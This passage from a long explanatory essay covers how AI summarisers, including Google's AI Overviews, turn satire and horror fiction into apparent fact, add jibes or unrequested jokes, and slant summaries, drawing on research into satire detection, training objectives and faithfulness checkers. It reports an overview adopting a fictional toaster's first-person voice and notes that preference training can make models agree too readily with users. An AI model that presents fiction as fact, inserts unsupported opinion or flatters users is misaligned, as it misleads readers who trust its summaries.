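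Google's overview for SCP-426 went further and adopted the voice of its source. In the story, SCP-426 is a toaster that causes everyone who mentions it to talk as if they were the toaster. The overview began "Hello, I am SCP-426" and described in the first person what "I" had done to people. A normal summary has its own voice and can explain that the source is a horror story. Harrison Dupré's report doesn't establish why this one didn't. The model may have copied the first person from a page about the toaster, or it may have followed the rule in the story as though it were an instruction.

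Most of these summaries have a reasonable defence, because people who describe fiction often leave out the words "in the story". "Hamlet kills Polonius" is a good sentence in a guide to the play because its readers know the play is fiction. Harrison Dupré accepts that most people who search for an SCP number are probably fans. To them, the summary of "Ed's Head" is a description of the plot.

But some searchers will be children who have seen a frightening video and want to know whether the monster exists. The overview gives them the wrong answer, and adding the words "in a horror story" would correct it without making the overview less useful to fans. Some overviews did mention the "lore" or the SCP "universe", but people who have never heard of the project may not know that these words indicate fiction.

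Google may already have fixed part of the problem. The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) reports that when another site, Digital Trends, repeated the searches, some overviews described the creatures as "fictional". Google hadn't answered Futurism's questions, so it isn't clear what changed. The limits on satire and humour that it announced in 2024 may never have covered horror. When someone searches for a particular story, the overview should use it and label it as fiction rather than exclude it.

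### When the summariser adds the joke

In the cases so far, the joke or the fiction came from the source, but a summariser can also make fun of a serious source. The British journalist John Crace does this in "The Digested Read", a *Guardian* column that retells a book in a few hundred words as a parody of its author's style.

If the transport minister published a memoir, a parody digest might have him say, "I took full responsibility, and immediately gave it to the engineers." He would never have written that, and the line implies a criticism that the memoir doesn't contain. The digest is unfaithful by a strict definition, but it is honest if readers know it is a parody. A critical abstract is acceptable for the same reason. The title and reputation of a regular newspaper column make the parody clear before anyone starts to read.

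An honest parody can still be a poor source of information. A parody digest mixes evaluation and summary in every sentence, whereas a critical abstract can keep them apart. Someone who hasn't read the minister's memoir may guess that the line about the engineers is a joke, but can't tell whether the minister really met them in a flooded tunnel on his birthday. The label is therefore a warning not to rely on the details, so the digest can't replace an ordinary summary.

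The label also has to stay with the text. If an AI assistant found the digest and quoted the line about responsibility in an answer about the minister, it would turn a labelled parody into a false quotation. Something similar happened to *The Onion*'s advice on rocks after a geology website republished it.

Chatbots can write comic summaries too. A user who asks for a summary of a parliamentary debate in the style of a bored teenager knows to expect jokes. A joking persona chosen by the company gives readers less warning. xAI launched Grok in 2023 as a chatbot with a sense of humour, but someone who sees its summary of the news on X may not know this, or may assume that its news summaries are serious. Some models have also learned from summaries written by joking forum users, which may lead them to make jokes that nobody requested.

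The need for a label depends partly on how obvious the joke is. Hardly anyone would believe that a railway will open after the end of the universe, but a subtler joke is more likely to mislead. Readers could take "The minister thanked passengers for their patience and their money" for a real quotation from a tactless speech. A chatbot that hasn't been asked for comedy should leave such remarks out of the summary, or put them after it and present them as its own.

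### How well models understand satire

Current models can explain satire very well when someone tells them it is satire. Gupta and colleagues collected 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from the *Betoota Advocate*. They asked each model to identify the real event, person or phenomenon behind an article, and then to explain the satire. The models could search the web first. Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored both parts from 1 to 5.

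Four small, openly available models were tested on both collections, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 100 Betoota articles. The table gives the average scores for Betoota. The plain prompt asked for a straightforward explanation. The narrator prompt explained Booth's idea and asked the model to describe what the narrator presents, what the implied author believes, and how the gap between them creates the satire.

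| Model | Real target: plain / narrator prompt | Explanation: plain / narrator prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.00 / 1.93 | 2.00 / 2.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.76 / 1.97 | 2.75 / 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.03 / 2.14 | 2.31 / 3.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 / 1.97 | 2.83 / 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.08 / 4.14 | 4.91 / 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.48 / 4.54 | 4.98 / 5.00 |

Roughly half of the small models' answers got the lowest score for identifying the real target, often because the model had restated invented people and events as fact. *The Onion* published a story about a man who reaches the bottom of an ice cream carton just as he is hitting his stride. When asked for the real phenomenon behind it, a model answered that a man named Billy Crenshaw was disappointed about his ice cream. The judge answered that the story mocks the use of sporting language for overeating. In another case, a model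 reported as fact that a fictional girlfriend had 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment.

A model can also explain satire fairly well and still treat part of it as fact. One article described Canada as a "minnow nation" that had surprised everyone by winning a gold medal at the Winter Olympics. A small model's explanation correctly named the real skier, Mikaël Kingsbury, and scored 4 out of 5, but it took the joke about Canada being a struggling underdog literally.

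The narrator prompt improved every small model's explanations, but a third prompt with the same four steps and none of Booth's terms did even better in seven of eight comparisons. The models seem to have benefited mainly from having the task divided into steps, though the distinction between narrator and implied author is useful for defining the failure. The answers to the step-by-step prompts were also longer, which may have raised the judge's scores.

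In an attempt to improve the models' results, a model labelled each sentence of an article as real or exaggerated before the main task. Scores for the real target instead fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, apparently because the models ignored real events mentioned in exaggerated sentences. Satire often can't be sorted into true sentences and jokes, because a single sentence may contain both a fact and a joke.

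The prompts told every model that the article was satirical, so the experiment tested whether models could explain satire, not whether they could spot it. The judge had no reference answers, and the three people who checked it were the paper's own authors. They gave 50 of Llama's answers an average of 2.70 for the real target, compared with the judge's 1.98, so the small models may be somewhat better than their scores in the table indicate. Nobody checked GPT-5.6's scores in the same way. Still, the gap between the small models and GPT-5.6 is too wide for a slightly harsh judge to explain.

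Classifiers, programs trained to sort texts into categories, try to detect satire directly. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, trained ten small language models to distinguish satire from fake news, using 20,000 titles of posts on the discussion site Reddit. Half the titles were satire, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model was right 87.58% of the time, which is impressive for titles averaging 83 characters. But a summariser has to distinguish satire from everything else it might be given, most of which is neither satire nor fake news. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that earlier classifiers of this kind had learned superficial features of style instead of the content of the jokes. Such a classifier might miss satire from an unfamiliar publication.

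*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models repeat satire they may have seen in training. A language model turned satirical articles and ironic Reddit posts into questions in English, French and Spanish, and people reviewed the results. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right National Rally won an election. A model failed if it confidently named Italy, the answer in the satirical story. It passed if it rejected the premise or said it didn't know. The models weren't given the source texts during the test, so it measures what they state from memory, not how they summarise.

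*Phare LLM benchmark V2*, a later report from Giskard, the company behind the test, finds that more capable models are safer on misinformation and that the extra weakness in French and Spanish is shrinking. But in December 2025, Giskard (2025) also reported that resistance to misinformation had "hit a ceiling", with the newest leading models no better on factual questions than those of 18 months earlier. Both could be true if large models do better than small ones of the same age, but each new flagship only matches the last. Neither report covers the models of 2026.

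### Why products still fail

If GPT-5.6 can explain an article from the *Betoota Advocate*, it seems odd that a search engine would report a crawling head as fact. Researchers have tested a few possible reasons, but not in the products that failed.

The best-tested explanation for why models take satire as fact is brevity. Le Jeune and colleagues put satirical questions to 17 models with either neutral instructions or instructions to be brief. Brevity made 11 models significantly worse at resisting satire, and performance fell by up to 20%. The language models that judged the answers might have preferred long ones, so the researchers checked 50 answers of each kind by hand and found three errors in each group. They suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false, but this is a guess, and a model needs only a few words to say that something is satire. The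 result may well apply to summaries, since they are short, but the models were answering from memory and are now old.

The wording of a question can matter too. Someone who asks how many rocks to eat assumes that the answer isn't zero. A separate part of *Phare* tested models on false claims about subjects such as pseudoscience, urban legends and legendary animals. Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting a claim when the user sounded confident of it, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. The claims didn't come from satirical articles, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly.

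Products may also use weaker models than the ones that do well in tests. A search engine has to answer a huge number of queries cheaply, and Google described the model behind AI Overviews only as "customized". Gupta and colleagues show that the choice of model could matter a lot, but their experiment doesn't show which model wrote about the toaster or whether a stronger one would have avoided the mistake.

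A lack of local knowledge is another possible explanation. The small models classified the narrators in *The Onion* better than those in the *Betoota Advocate*, which might reflect greater knowledge of American life. But the study used only one publication from each country, and the Australian one may be harder to understand. The people who checked the judge also agreed poorly about these classifications. A lack of local knowledge wouldn't explain the toaster, since a reader doesn't need to know local politics or slang to doubt that it exists.

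Lost context fits the advice to eat rocks best, but the evidence for this explanation is Google's own account, not an experiment. A model that receives a passage without the name of its original publisher has to recognise the satire from the words alone. Lost context can't fully explain the errors about the SCP files, because the overviews named the SCP Foundation and still treated it as a real organisation.

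I think the most plausible reason for the difference is the instruction each model receives, though this is untested. Gupta and colleagues told their models to analyse satire, whereas a search engine prompts its model to answer a question from the pages it has found. A model may be able to recognise a joke and still not check for one.

Researchers could settle this by asking one strong model for two-sentence summaries of the same Betoota articles, with and without a warning that they are satire, and with and without the name of the website.

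Finally, the failures may be rare. Harrison Dupré found 20 bad overviews by looking for them, and didn't report how many searches gave a correct answer. The Next Web cites an estimate that about 91% of AI Overviews are accurate, but notes that the rest still add up to a vast number of wrong answers across trillions of searches. A model could therefore recognise almost all satire and still make enough mistakes for journalists to find a new example every week.

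## Why human and machine summarisers add what the source does not say

Grok filled out its story about Klay Thompson with the usual details of a short crime report. People fill out stories in the same way, and psychologists have studied this for about a century.

### Retelling a ghost story

In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how British volunteers read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retold it from memory after various intervals. In the story, two young men meet a war party travelling by canoe. One refuses to join because he might die and his relatives don't know where he is. The other goes, and during the battle his companions tell him that the enemy has shot him. He feels no pain and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone about the fight. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth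 and he dies. The story never explains what the black thing is.

DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces one volunteer's version of the story from 20 hours later. It keeps most of the plot and even the black thing. But the canoe has become a boat, and the man who stays behind does so "on the ground of family ties", with no mention of the danger. The biggest change is that somebody shouts during the fight that the enemy are ghosts, whereas in the original the young man concludes this about his own side.

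Other volunteers went further, turning canoes into rowing boats and "something black" into foam at the mouth, as Schwartz reports in *Remembering Bartlett*. Foam is a recognisable symptom, so the second change suggests a medical explanation for something the story left mysterious.

Bartlett's explanation was that people remember using schemas, which are expectations about how things usually go. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, his volunteers changed the order of events, left out what didn't fit and added causal connections they felt were missing. Machine summaries sometimes supply a missing cause too, such as the "security concerns" one browser gave as Trump's reason for not discussing immigration raids.

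Bartlett had already noticed something similar with pictures. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes how Bartlett showed people designs for a fraction of a second and asked what they had seen. A person who called one design a pick-axe drew it with pointed prongs. Another called it a turf-cutter and drew it with a rounded blade, and several who called it an anchor enlarged the ring at the top. The viewers supplied these names themselves, and their drawings changed to match. A summariser who thinks of a minister's explanation as an excuse might make it sound weaker in the same way, though Bartlett didn't test that.

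Later psychologists criticised Bartlett's methods as loose, and for decades nobody repeated his main result, until Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* Their volunteers recalled the story after 15 minutes and again after a week, and those the researchers could still find recalled it again after six months. The volunteers forgot more as time passed, and a growing proportion of what they recalled was distorted. At the long delays they also added statements of their own.

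These experiments are only partly relevant to summaries. Bartlett's volunteers worked from memory, whereas a journalist or librarian can usually check the source. Bartlett also recorded some detailed and accurate recall, and later experimenters found that people retell a story more accurately to a strict audience than to a lenient one. The best-known changes concern events and reasons rather than judgements of the characters. Schemas are therefore a well-tested explanation for invented details, but only a plausible one for contemptuous remarks.

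### Jokes on Reddit

Some summarisers add things on purpose. On the discussion site Reddit, people often end a long post with a line headed "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". The post's author usually writes this line, and so can draw on knowledge that the post doesn't contain. The line may also be a punchline, such as "TL;DR: never trust a man who owns a blowtorch" after six paragraphs about how a date set fire to the kitchen.

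That invented example leaves out almost everything in the post, but it does little harm on Reddit because the full post is directly above it and the opinion is the author's own. The joke becomes a problem when someone copies the post and its last line into a collection of texts and summaries, where it serves as an example of how to summarise. Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) built such a collection in *TL;DR*, gathering about four million pairs of Reddit posts and summaries to train summarisation programs.

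### Wikipedia's rules and the 2025 trial

Wikipedia also relies on volunteers, but its neutrality policy forbids editorialising. Editors may report an opinion only if they attribute it to whoever holds it. In the policy's example, an editor can't state as fact that "John Doe is the best baseball player", but can name the people who praised him or give a checkable fact instead, such as that he had the highest batting average in the major leagues over certain years. The policy also warns that writing "claimed" instead of "said" can make a speaker sound unreliable.

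Enforcement mostly happens after publication. Any editor who notices a slanted sentence can reword it or restore an earlier version, and editors who disagree can argue about it on the article's discussion page. Under the policy, they should rewrite biased passages where possible and not delete information merely because it seems biased. Bots catch some of the cruder vandalism. Many editors could challenge a slanted sentence on a busy page, but one on an obscure page may survive longer.

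In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of machine-written summaries at the top of articles on the mobile site, to help people who find the articles hard to read. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, a small earlier experiment had gone better than expected, with readers trusting the summaries a great deal, and the foundation planned to have people check all of them. Editors objected so strongly that the foundation paused the project the same month.

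Wikipedia editors' reasons for opposing the trial of AI-generated summaries included the risk of errors, the damage to Wikipedia's reputation and the lack of notice. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers, and praised Wikipedia as "a byword for sober boringness". Another conceded that human editors introduce slant too, but argued that their biases even out because there are so many of them. The trial would have put text from a single AI model with known neutrality problems at the top of every article, and editors would have had no control over it.

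This is a good argument about procedure. A volunteer who likes the word "controversial" can add it only to the articles they edit, but a model with the same habit could put it at the top of thousands. The foundation's finding that readers trusted the summaries makes the worry more serious, since trusting readers are less likely to check. But the trial never ran, so nobody learned from it how often the summaries were slanted. In March 2026 Wikipedia's English-language editors went further and banned using large language models to write or rewrite articles, except for translation and for copy-editing one's own prose.

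### What models learned from journalists

Journalists' summaries can teach a model to add things too, as Maynez and colleagues found in 2020. They worked with XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote the article. This summary is the article's introduction, and the rest of the article serves as the source. Journalists often put a full name or a date in the introduction and don't repeat it, so the summary contains facts that the source lacks.

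Three trained annotators checked the summaries of 500 of these articles. The table gives the percentage of summaries with unsupported content, counting a summary only if all three annotators marked the same fault in at least one word. Extrinsic content is information that the article does not contain, and intrinsic content misrepresents what the article says.

| Who or what wrote the summaries | Any unsupported content | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
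|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| PTGEN | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| TCONVS2S | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| TRANS2S | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
| BERTS2S | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |

More than three-quarters of the human summaries contained something the article didn't support. So did a similar share of the summaries by programs trained on such examples, as one would expect if the programs had learned the journalists' habit. But the journalists' additions were presumably true, whereas the programs' were mostly wrong. The programs had learned that a summary should contain a first name or a year, but they lacked the journalist's knowledge of which one. Imitation explains the intrinsic errors less well, since the programs made more than twice as many as the journalists. Maynez and colleagues attribute those errors to the programs' poor understanding of the articles.

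In *FEQA* (2020), people judged the faithfulness of sentences from programs trained either on XSum or on CNN/DailyMail, a news collection whose summaries stay much closer to the wording of the article. The programs trained on XSum were much less faithful, and two of them made errors in more than half of their sentences. They more often added material, while those trained on CNN/DailyMail more often contradicted the article. But XSum also demands more rewriting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning from unfaithful examples from the effect of a harder task.

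Researchers usually ranked programs by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human one, and this did little to discourage additions. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* notes that a summary can contain a lot of unsupported content and still score well. A summary that wrongly named "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as mayor of London scored 45.7 out of 100 for matching single words, not far below the 50.0 of one that correctly named Zac Goldsmith as a candidate.

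### Why the training loss permits a jibe

The standard way to train a summariser is to give it a source and the beginning of a human summary, have it predict the next word, and then adjust it so that the correct word becomes more probable. The adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss. For one summary it is

L = −Σ log p(next word | source, earlier words)

where the sum runs over every word of the human summary, and p is the probability that the model gave to that word. With natural logarithms, a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61.

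Suppose the invented article about the late rail line comes with the summary "The minister made feeble excuses for the delay until 2028." The article supports "2028" but not "feeble". If the model gives each word a probability of 0.01, each adds 4.61 to the loss. Raising either probability to 0.5 reduces the loss by 3.91. The loss formula has no term for whether the source supports a word, so training rewards "feeble" as much as "2028".

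The source still matters indirectly. A model can predict "2028" by finding the date in the article, so training encourages it to use the article for such details. The word "feeble" isn't in the article, so the model can at best learn how often such words appear in summaries of this kind.

To see where this leads, suppose that 30% of the training summaries about ministers contain a jibe, and that nothing in the articles indicates which ones. Let q be the probability that the model gives to a jibe. Its average loss on this one choice is

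−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

which gives these values:

| Probability the model gives to a jibe | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

If q is the probability the model gives to a jibe, the loss is lowest where 0.3/q equals 0.7/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.3. A model that gives jibes a probability near zero has a high loss on the 30% of summaries that contain one. So a model that matches its data will produce a jibe about 30% of the time, even though none of the articles warranted one.

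That figure assumes that the program chooses its words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Many programs favour the most probable wording, which can raise or lower the rate. If one standard neutral phrase has a probability of 70%, a program that always picks the most likely phrase will never write the jibe. But if ten neutral phrases have 7% each and the jibe is a single phrase with 30%, the same program will write the jibe every time.

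The example is invented, though the mathematics behind it is certain. To show that a particular product makes jibes for this reason, someone would have to find the jibes in its training data, which outsiders can rarely see. Today's models also go through several later stages of training, which can change what they learned in the first.

### Training on human preferences

One way to discourage additions is to reward something other than resemblance to a human summary. Maynez and colleagues took four programs' summaries of each article and used a separate program to choose the one that the article most probably entailed. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for the best single program to 31.5%. The ROUGE score for single words fell from 38.4 to 35.9, as one would expect when the human summaries are full of additions.

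Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used people's judgements instead. Their method is the ancestor of much of the training behind today's chatbots, and they developed it on Reddit's TL;DR summaries. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on Reddit posts and their TL;DR lines with the standard loss.
2. Show people two summaries of the same post and ask which is better.
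3. Train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the summaries that people prefer.
4. Train the summariser to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model in step 1.

People preferred the results to the Reddit authors' own summaries in 61% of comparisons when the model had 1.3 billion parameters. They preferred the summaries from a model about ten times larger, with only the standard training, in 43%. Raters who want to know what a post is about will presumably prefer a plain summary to a joke, which may account for some of the improvement. But the experiment measured overall preference and didn't count jokes.

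The formula behind step 4 shows how such training can reduce the habit or preserve it. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of a summary is proportional to

old probability × exp(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Return to the model that writes a jibe 30% of the time, and suppose that its summaries with and without jibes are otherwise equally good. The result then depends on how the reward model scores a jibe:

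| Effect of a jibe on the score | Summaries with a jibe after training |
|---|---|
| Lowers it by 2β | 5% |
| Doesn't change it | 30% |
| Raises it by 2β | 76% |

If raters don't notice jibes, the model keeps writing them as often as before. If raters find them entertaining, it will write more, and if raters dislike them, it will write fewer but won't stop entirely. The outcome depends on what raters notice and like, and in *FEQA* people agreed less about faithfulness when summaries were more heavily reworded.

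Stiennon and colleagues also found that too much of this training makes summaries worse. When they trained the summariser to get high scores with too little restraint, people began to dislike its summaries, even though the reward model still scored them highly. One of these summaries insulted the man whose post it was summarising, saying he was "stubbornly" putting off gymnastics and ending with swearing about it.

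A later OpenAI study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), measured unsupported content more directly, in tasks such as summarising where the answer should use only the text supplied. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers, and a version trained on human preferences did so in 21%. But a version trained only to imitate answers that people had written for the purpose made up even less. Good examples may therefore explain more of the improvement than the preferences do.

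The evidence for current models is indirect, because companies rarely release versions of the same model with and without a particular stage of training. In early 2026, Xia and colleagues found invented claims in about 1% of the sentences in browser summaries. This suggests that models now invent much less, although the count isn't comparable with the one from 2020. Preference training may have introduced other faults. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) cites the common view that this training makes models agree too readily with users, because raters reward answers they find agreeable. Raters who prefer a true sentence to one that is faithful to the source could also teach a model to correct its sources without saying so, though the results of Zahraei and colleagues don't establish which part of training is responsible.

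### Background knowledge and mixed sources

A well-trained model can still add things because of the material it works from. Background knowledge is the best-tested of these causes. Zahraei and colleagues used paired documents to isolate its effect and found that models were less faithful to claims that conflicted with what they had learned.

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* found a similar effect with Bartlett's story, "The War of the Ghosts". The researchers compressed the story, trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on its own reconstruction of it, then gave the model the opening words and let it continue. The retelling shifted towards the model's background knowledge, as the volunteers' versions had, and was more distorted than the reconstruction used for training. The model was recalling the story without the text, so the result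 explains additions made from memory better than additions made with the article in view.

Machines don't necessarily add more than people do. When researchers asked both to retell a story, people introduced more new material than ChatGPT (*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*). One reason may be that people recall their own experience of reading the story as well as its words.

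Mixing several sources is a plausible cause, but no one has properly tested it. An assistant that reads a news report and an opinion column about the same tariffs can easily attribute the columnist's opinion to the reporter. Gemini did something like this when it credited SVT with other people's criticism of Viktor Orbán. But the browser summaries that merged two speakers into one show that a single article can cause the same confusion. Researchers could measure how much the number of sources matters by asking one model the same question with one, three and eight sources, while keeping the relevant facts the same.

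### Summaries written for one side

Instructions can also change a summary, as when models wrote left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the news on request. Lawyers have a reason to give such instructions, since their job is to argue for one side. Cho and colleagues tested how a model summarises a court ruling in the role of a lawyer.

One study had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. Each model summarised every ruling four times, which produced 1,600 summaries. For criminal cases, the models wrote as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence attorney and with no role. For private cases, they wrote as an attorney for each side instead of as the prosecutor and defence attorney. Two other language models listed the facts and legal reasoning in each ruling, labelled each item as good or bad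 for one side, and checked whether it appeared in the summary.

Summaries written for the defence or for a party in a private case included fewer of the facts than those written for a judge or with no role, but they weren't shorter. In criminal cases, o1 wrote an average of 670 words as a defence attorney and 337 with no role. Something other than the court's facts must have filled the extra space. The prompt suggests it was argument, since the model had to summarise arguments supporting the client and then "anticipate and refute likely counterarguments". A refutation that the court never made would be unsupported content. The study measured only what the summaries left out, so it can't show how much of the extra text had no basis in the ruling.

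The favourability scores are surprisingly small. Cho and colleagues subtracted the share of unfavourable facts that a summary included from the share of favourable ones, so a score of zero means that the summary included equal shares of both. The table gives the results for criminal cases, where a positive score means that the summary favoured the defence.

| Role | Score from GPT-4o | Score from DeepSeek |
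|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Defence attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 |

The defence attorney's summaries favoured the defence by one or two percentage points more than the prosecutor's did. But the summaries with no role favoured it more than either, and most of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated measurements. The paper calls the patterns in criminal law "strong and consistent", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

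Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much clearer difference. They read the summaries of ten cases and judged all of o1's defence summaries to be favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Ten cases is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. The slant was probably in the arguments and wording, which a count of facts would miss. For example, a defence summary can include the damaging facts and then explain them away at length.

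The experiment shows that the prompts changed the summaries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the role. Each role came with its own instructions, and the attorneys' were to make one-sided arguments. The prosecutor's instructions, which follow Swiss law, were to give facts on both sides, and the prosecutor's summaries were closer to the judge's on the researchers' measure of bias. A cleaner test would give every role the same instructions and change only the words "judge" and "defence attorney".

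A lawyer who asks for one side's arguments can't object to getting them, and a label such as "prepared for the defence" would make the slant clear to other readers. Cho and colleagues are more concerned about one-sided summaries that nobody requested. They suggest that a model could infer a user's profession from earlier conversations and adjust its summaries accordingly. A prosecutor and a defence attorney might then ask for a plain summary of the same ruling and get different ones, neither marked as partisan. The study didn't test this, since all of its roles were explicit.

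## How added opinion and parody are detected

An editor can find added opinion by comparing a summary with its source, but the journalists in the EBU's study reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. Checking thousands of summaries requires a program. Researchers designed most existing programs to find wrong facts, and a program that reliably catches a wrong date can still miss a sneer or a joke.

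### Checking one claim at a time

The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the summary into single claims. "The line will open in March 2028, two years late" becomes one claim about the date and another about the delay.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears on each claim. If the source is short, the program can use all of it.
3. Label each claim "supported", "contradicted" or, if the source does neither, "unverifiable".
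4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total:

faithfulness score = supported claims ÷ all claims

A summary with eight supported claims, one contradicted and one unverifiable therefore scores 80%.

The score depends on how finely the program splits the text into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This contains a claim about each state, but a program could keep splitting until it reached "California exists". Such trivial claims are nearly always supported, so they raise the score without improving the summary. Many studies avoid the problem by treating each sentence as one claim, as Xia and colleagues did for the browser summaries.

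Each claim also has to keep enough context to make sense alone. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the program shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker with access to other sources might find that he opposes regulating AI and wrongly mark the claim false.

The labelling step has changed the most. Question-answering checkers, such as QAFactEval from 2022, turn the summary into questions. Given "The line will open in March 2029", such a program generates a question about when the line will open, finds the answer in the source, and compares the two dates. Entailment checkers, such as SummaC and AlignScore, estimate directly whether the source entails the sentence. In 2024 MiniCheck, a small model trained on artificial examples, matched GPT-4 at this task.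 Many researchers now ask a large language model, known as an LLM judge, whether the source supports a claim. According to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), the newest type is the "decision model", which answers a closed question with a probability instead of text.

### How often the checkers are right

The main public test, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepted every claim would score 50%.

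In November 2026 the best checkers scored about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, combines the answers of three models and was level with the best single model. Its two founders sell the system, but they have published its answers so that others can check the score. The average hides large differences between types of summary:

| Collection | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
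|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| News summaries of several sentences | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 64.9% | 85.0% |

The longer news summaries are the most like those that readers get from a browser. GauntletScore missed 24 of the 57 faulty ones, while one of its component models, which checked each summary as a whole, missed 36. The combined system was right about 15 summaries in this collection that the single model got wrong, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time and isolated a single wrong detail. An added opinion is also often the only fault in an otherwise good summary, which is a reason to check sentences separately.

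Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, report higher figures. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human labels on 86% to 89% of the summaries in two news collections. But these figures are plain accuracy, which can be high even for a checker that accepts every summary, if most are faithful. In the larger collection only 18.4% of the summaries were unfaithful, so accepting all of them would have been right 81.6% of the time.

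Some of the disagreements come from errors in the human labels. *FaithLens* (2025) cites a finding that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second test are ambiguous and 6.6% have the wrong label, so even a perfect checker would appear to make mistakes. Atasoy and colleagues had two people re-examine the disputed summaries. When the two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. However, both reviewers had co-written the paper, and they read the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them.

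### One sneer in ten sentences

Suppose a ten-sentence summary of the article about the late rail line gets every fact right, but one sentence reads "The minister made feeble excuses for the delay." If a checker labels only that sentence unsupported, the summary scores 90%, which is better than the average browser summary. A summary with one wrong date would get the same score. The score counts faults but doesn't measure their effect, so it can't show that the added opinion has turned a neutral report into a hostile one.

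A stricter rule would give the summary the score of its worst sentence. If a faithful sentence counts as 1 and an unfaithful one as 0, the average for this summary is 0.9 and the minimum is 0. Most definitions of faithfulness imply the minimum, but people who rate whole summaries seem to use something closer to the average. *Averaging Bias* had five language models label every sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared the results with people's overall verdicts. The average matched the verdicts better than the minimum did for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

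In one collection, 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models labelled unfaithful. A reviewer examined 28 of these sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful. A checker trained on such human labels may learn to accept a summary with one unfaithful sentence if the rest is good. The study looked only at facts, and people may be less likely to overlook a mocking remark than a factual error.

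The strict rule has the opposite drawback, since harmless background would also reduce the score to 0. Reporting the number of added opinions separately from the factual score would be more useful.

All of this assumes that the checker labels the sneer as unsupported, but some checkers remove it before testing. Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, first uses a language model to discard sentences that contain nothing verifiable and to rewrite partly verifiable ones so that only the verifiable part remains. It could reduce "The minister made feeble excuses for the delay" to "The minister gave reasons for the delay", which the article supports, and the summary would then score 100%. A separate sentence such as "What a shambles!" would be discarded, leaving nine supported claims out of nine.

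Other programs do much the same. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allow a model to stop with the answer "No verifiable claim". GauntletScore's ordinary reports list opinions and forecasts but don't score them. This makes sense for checking facts about the world, since no evidence could settle whether an excuse is feeble. But when a summary calls an excuse feeble, anyone can read the source to see whether it does too. A checker for summaries should keep the opinions and test whether the same person holds each one in the source.

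### Judgement words and missing speakers

Some opinions are hard to test even when the checker keeps them. The article describes the line as two years late, which may or may not entail "a serious delay". Most people would probably accept "serious" and fewer would accept "embarrassing", but there is no obvious cutoff.

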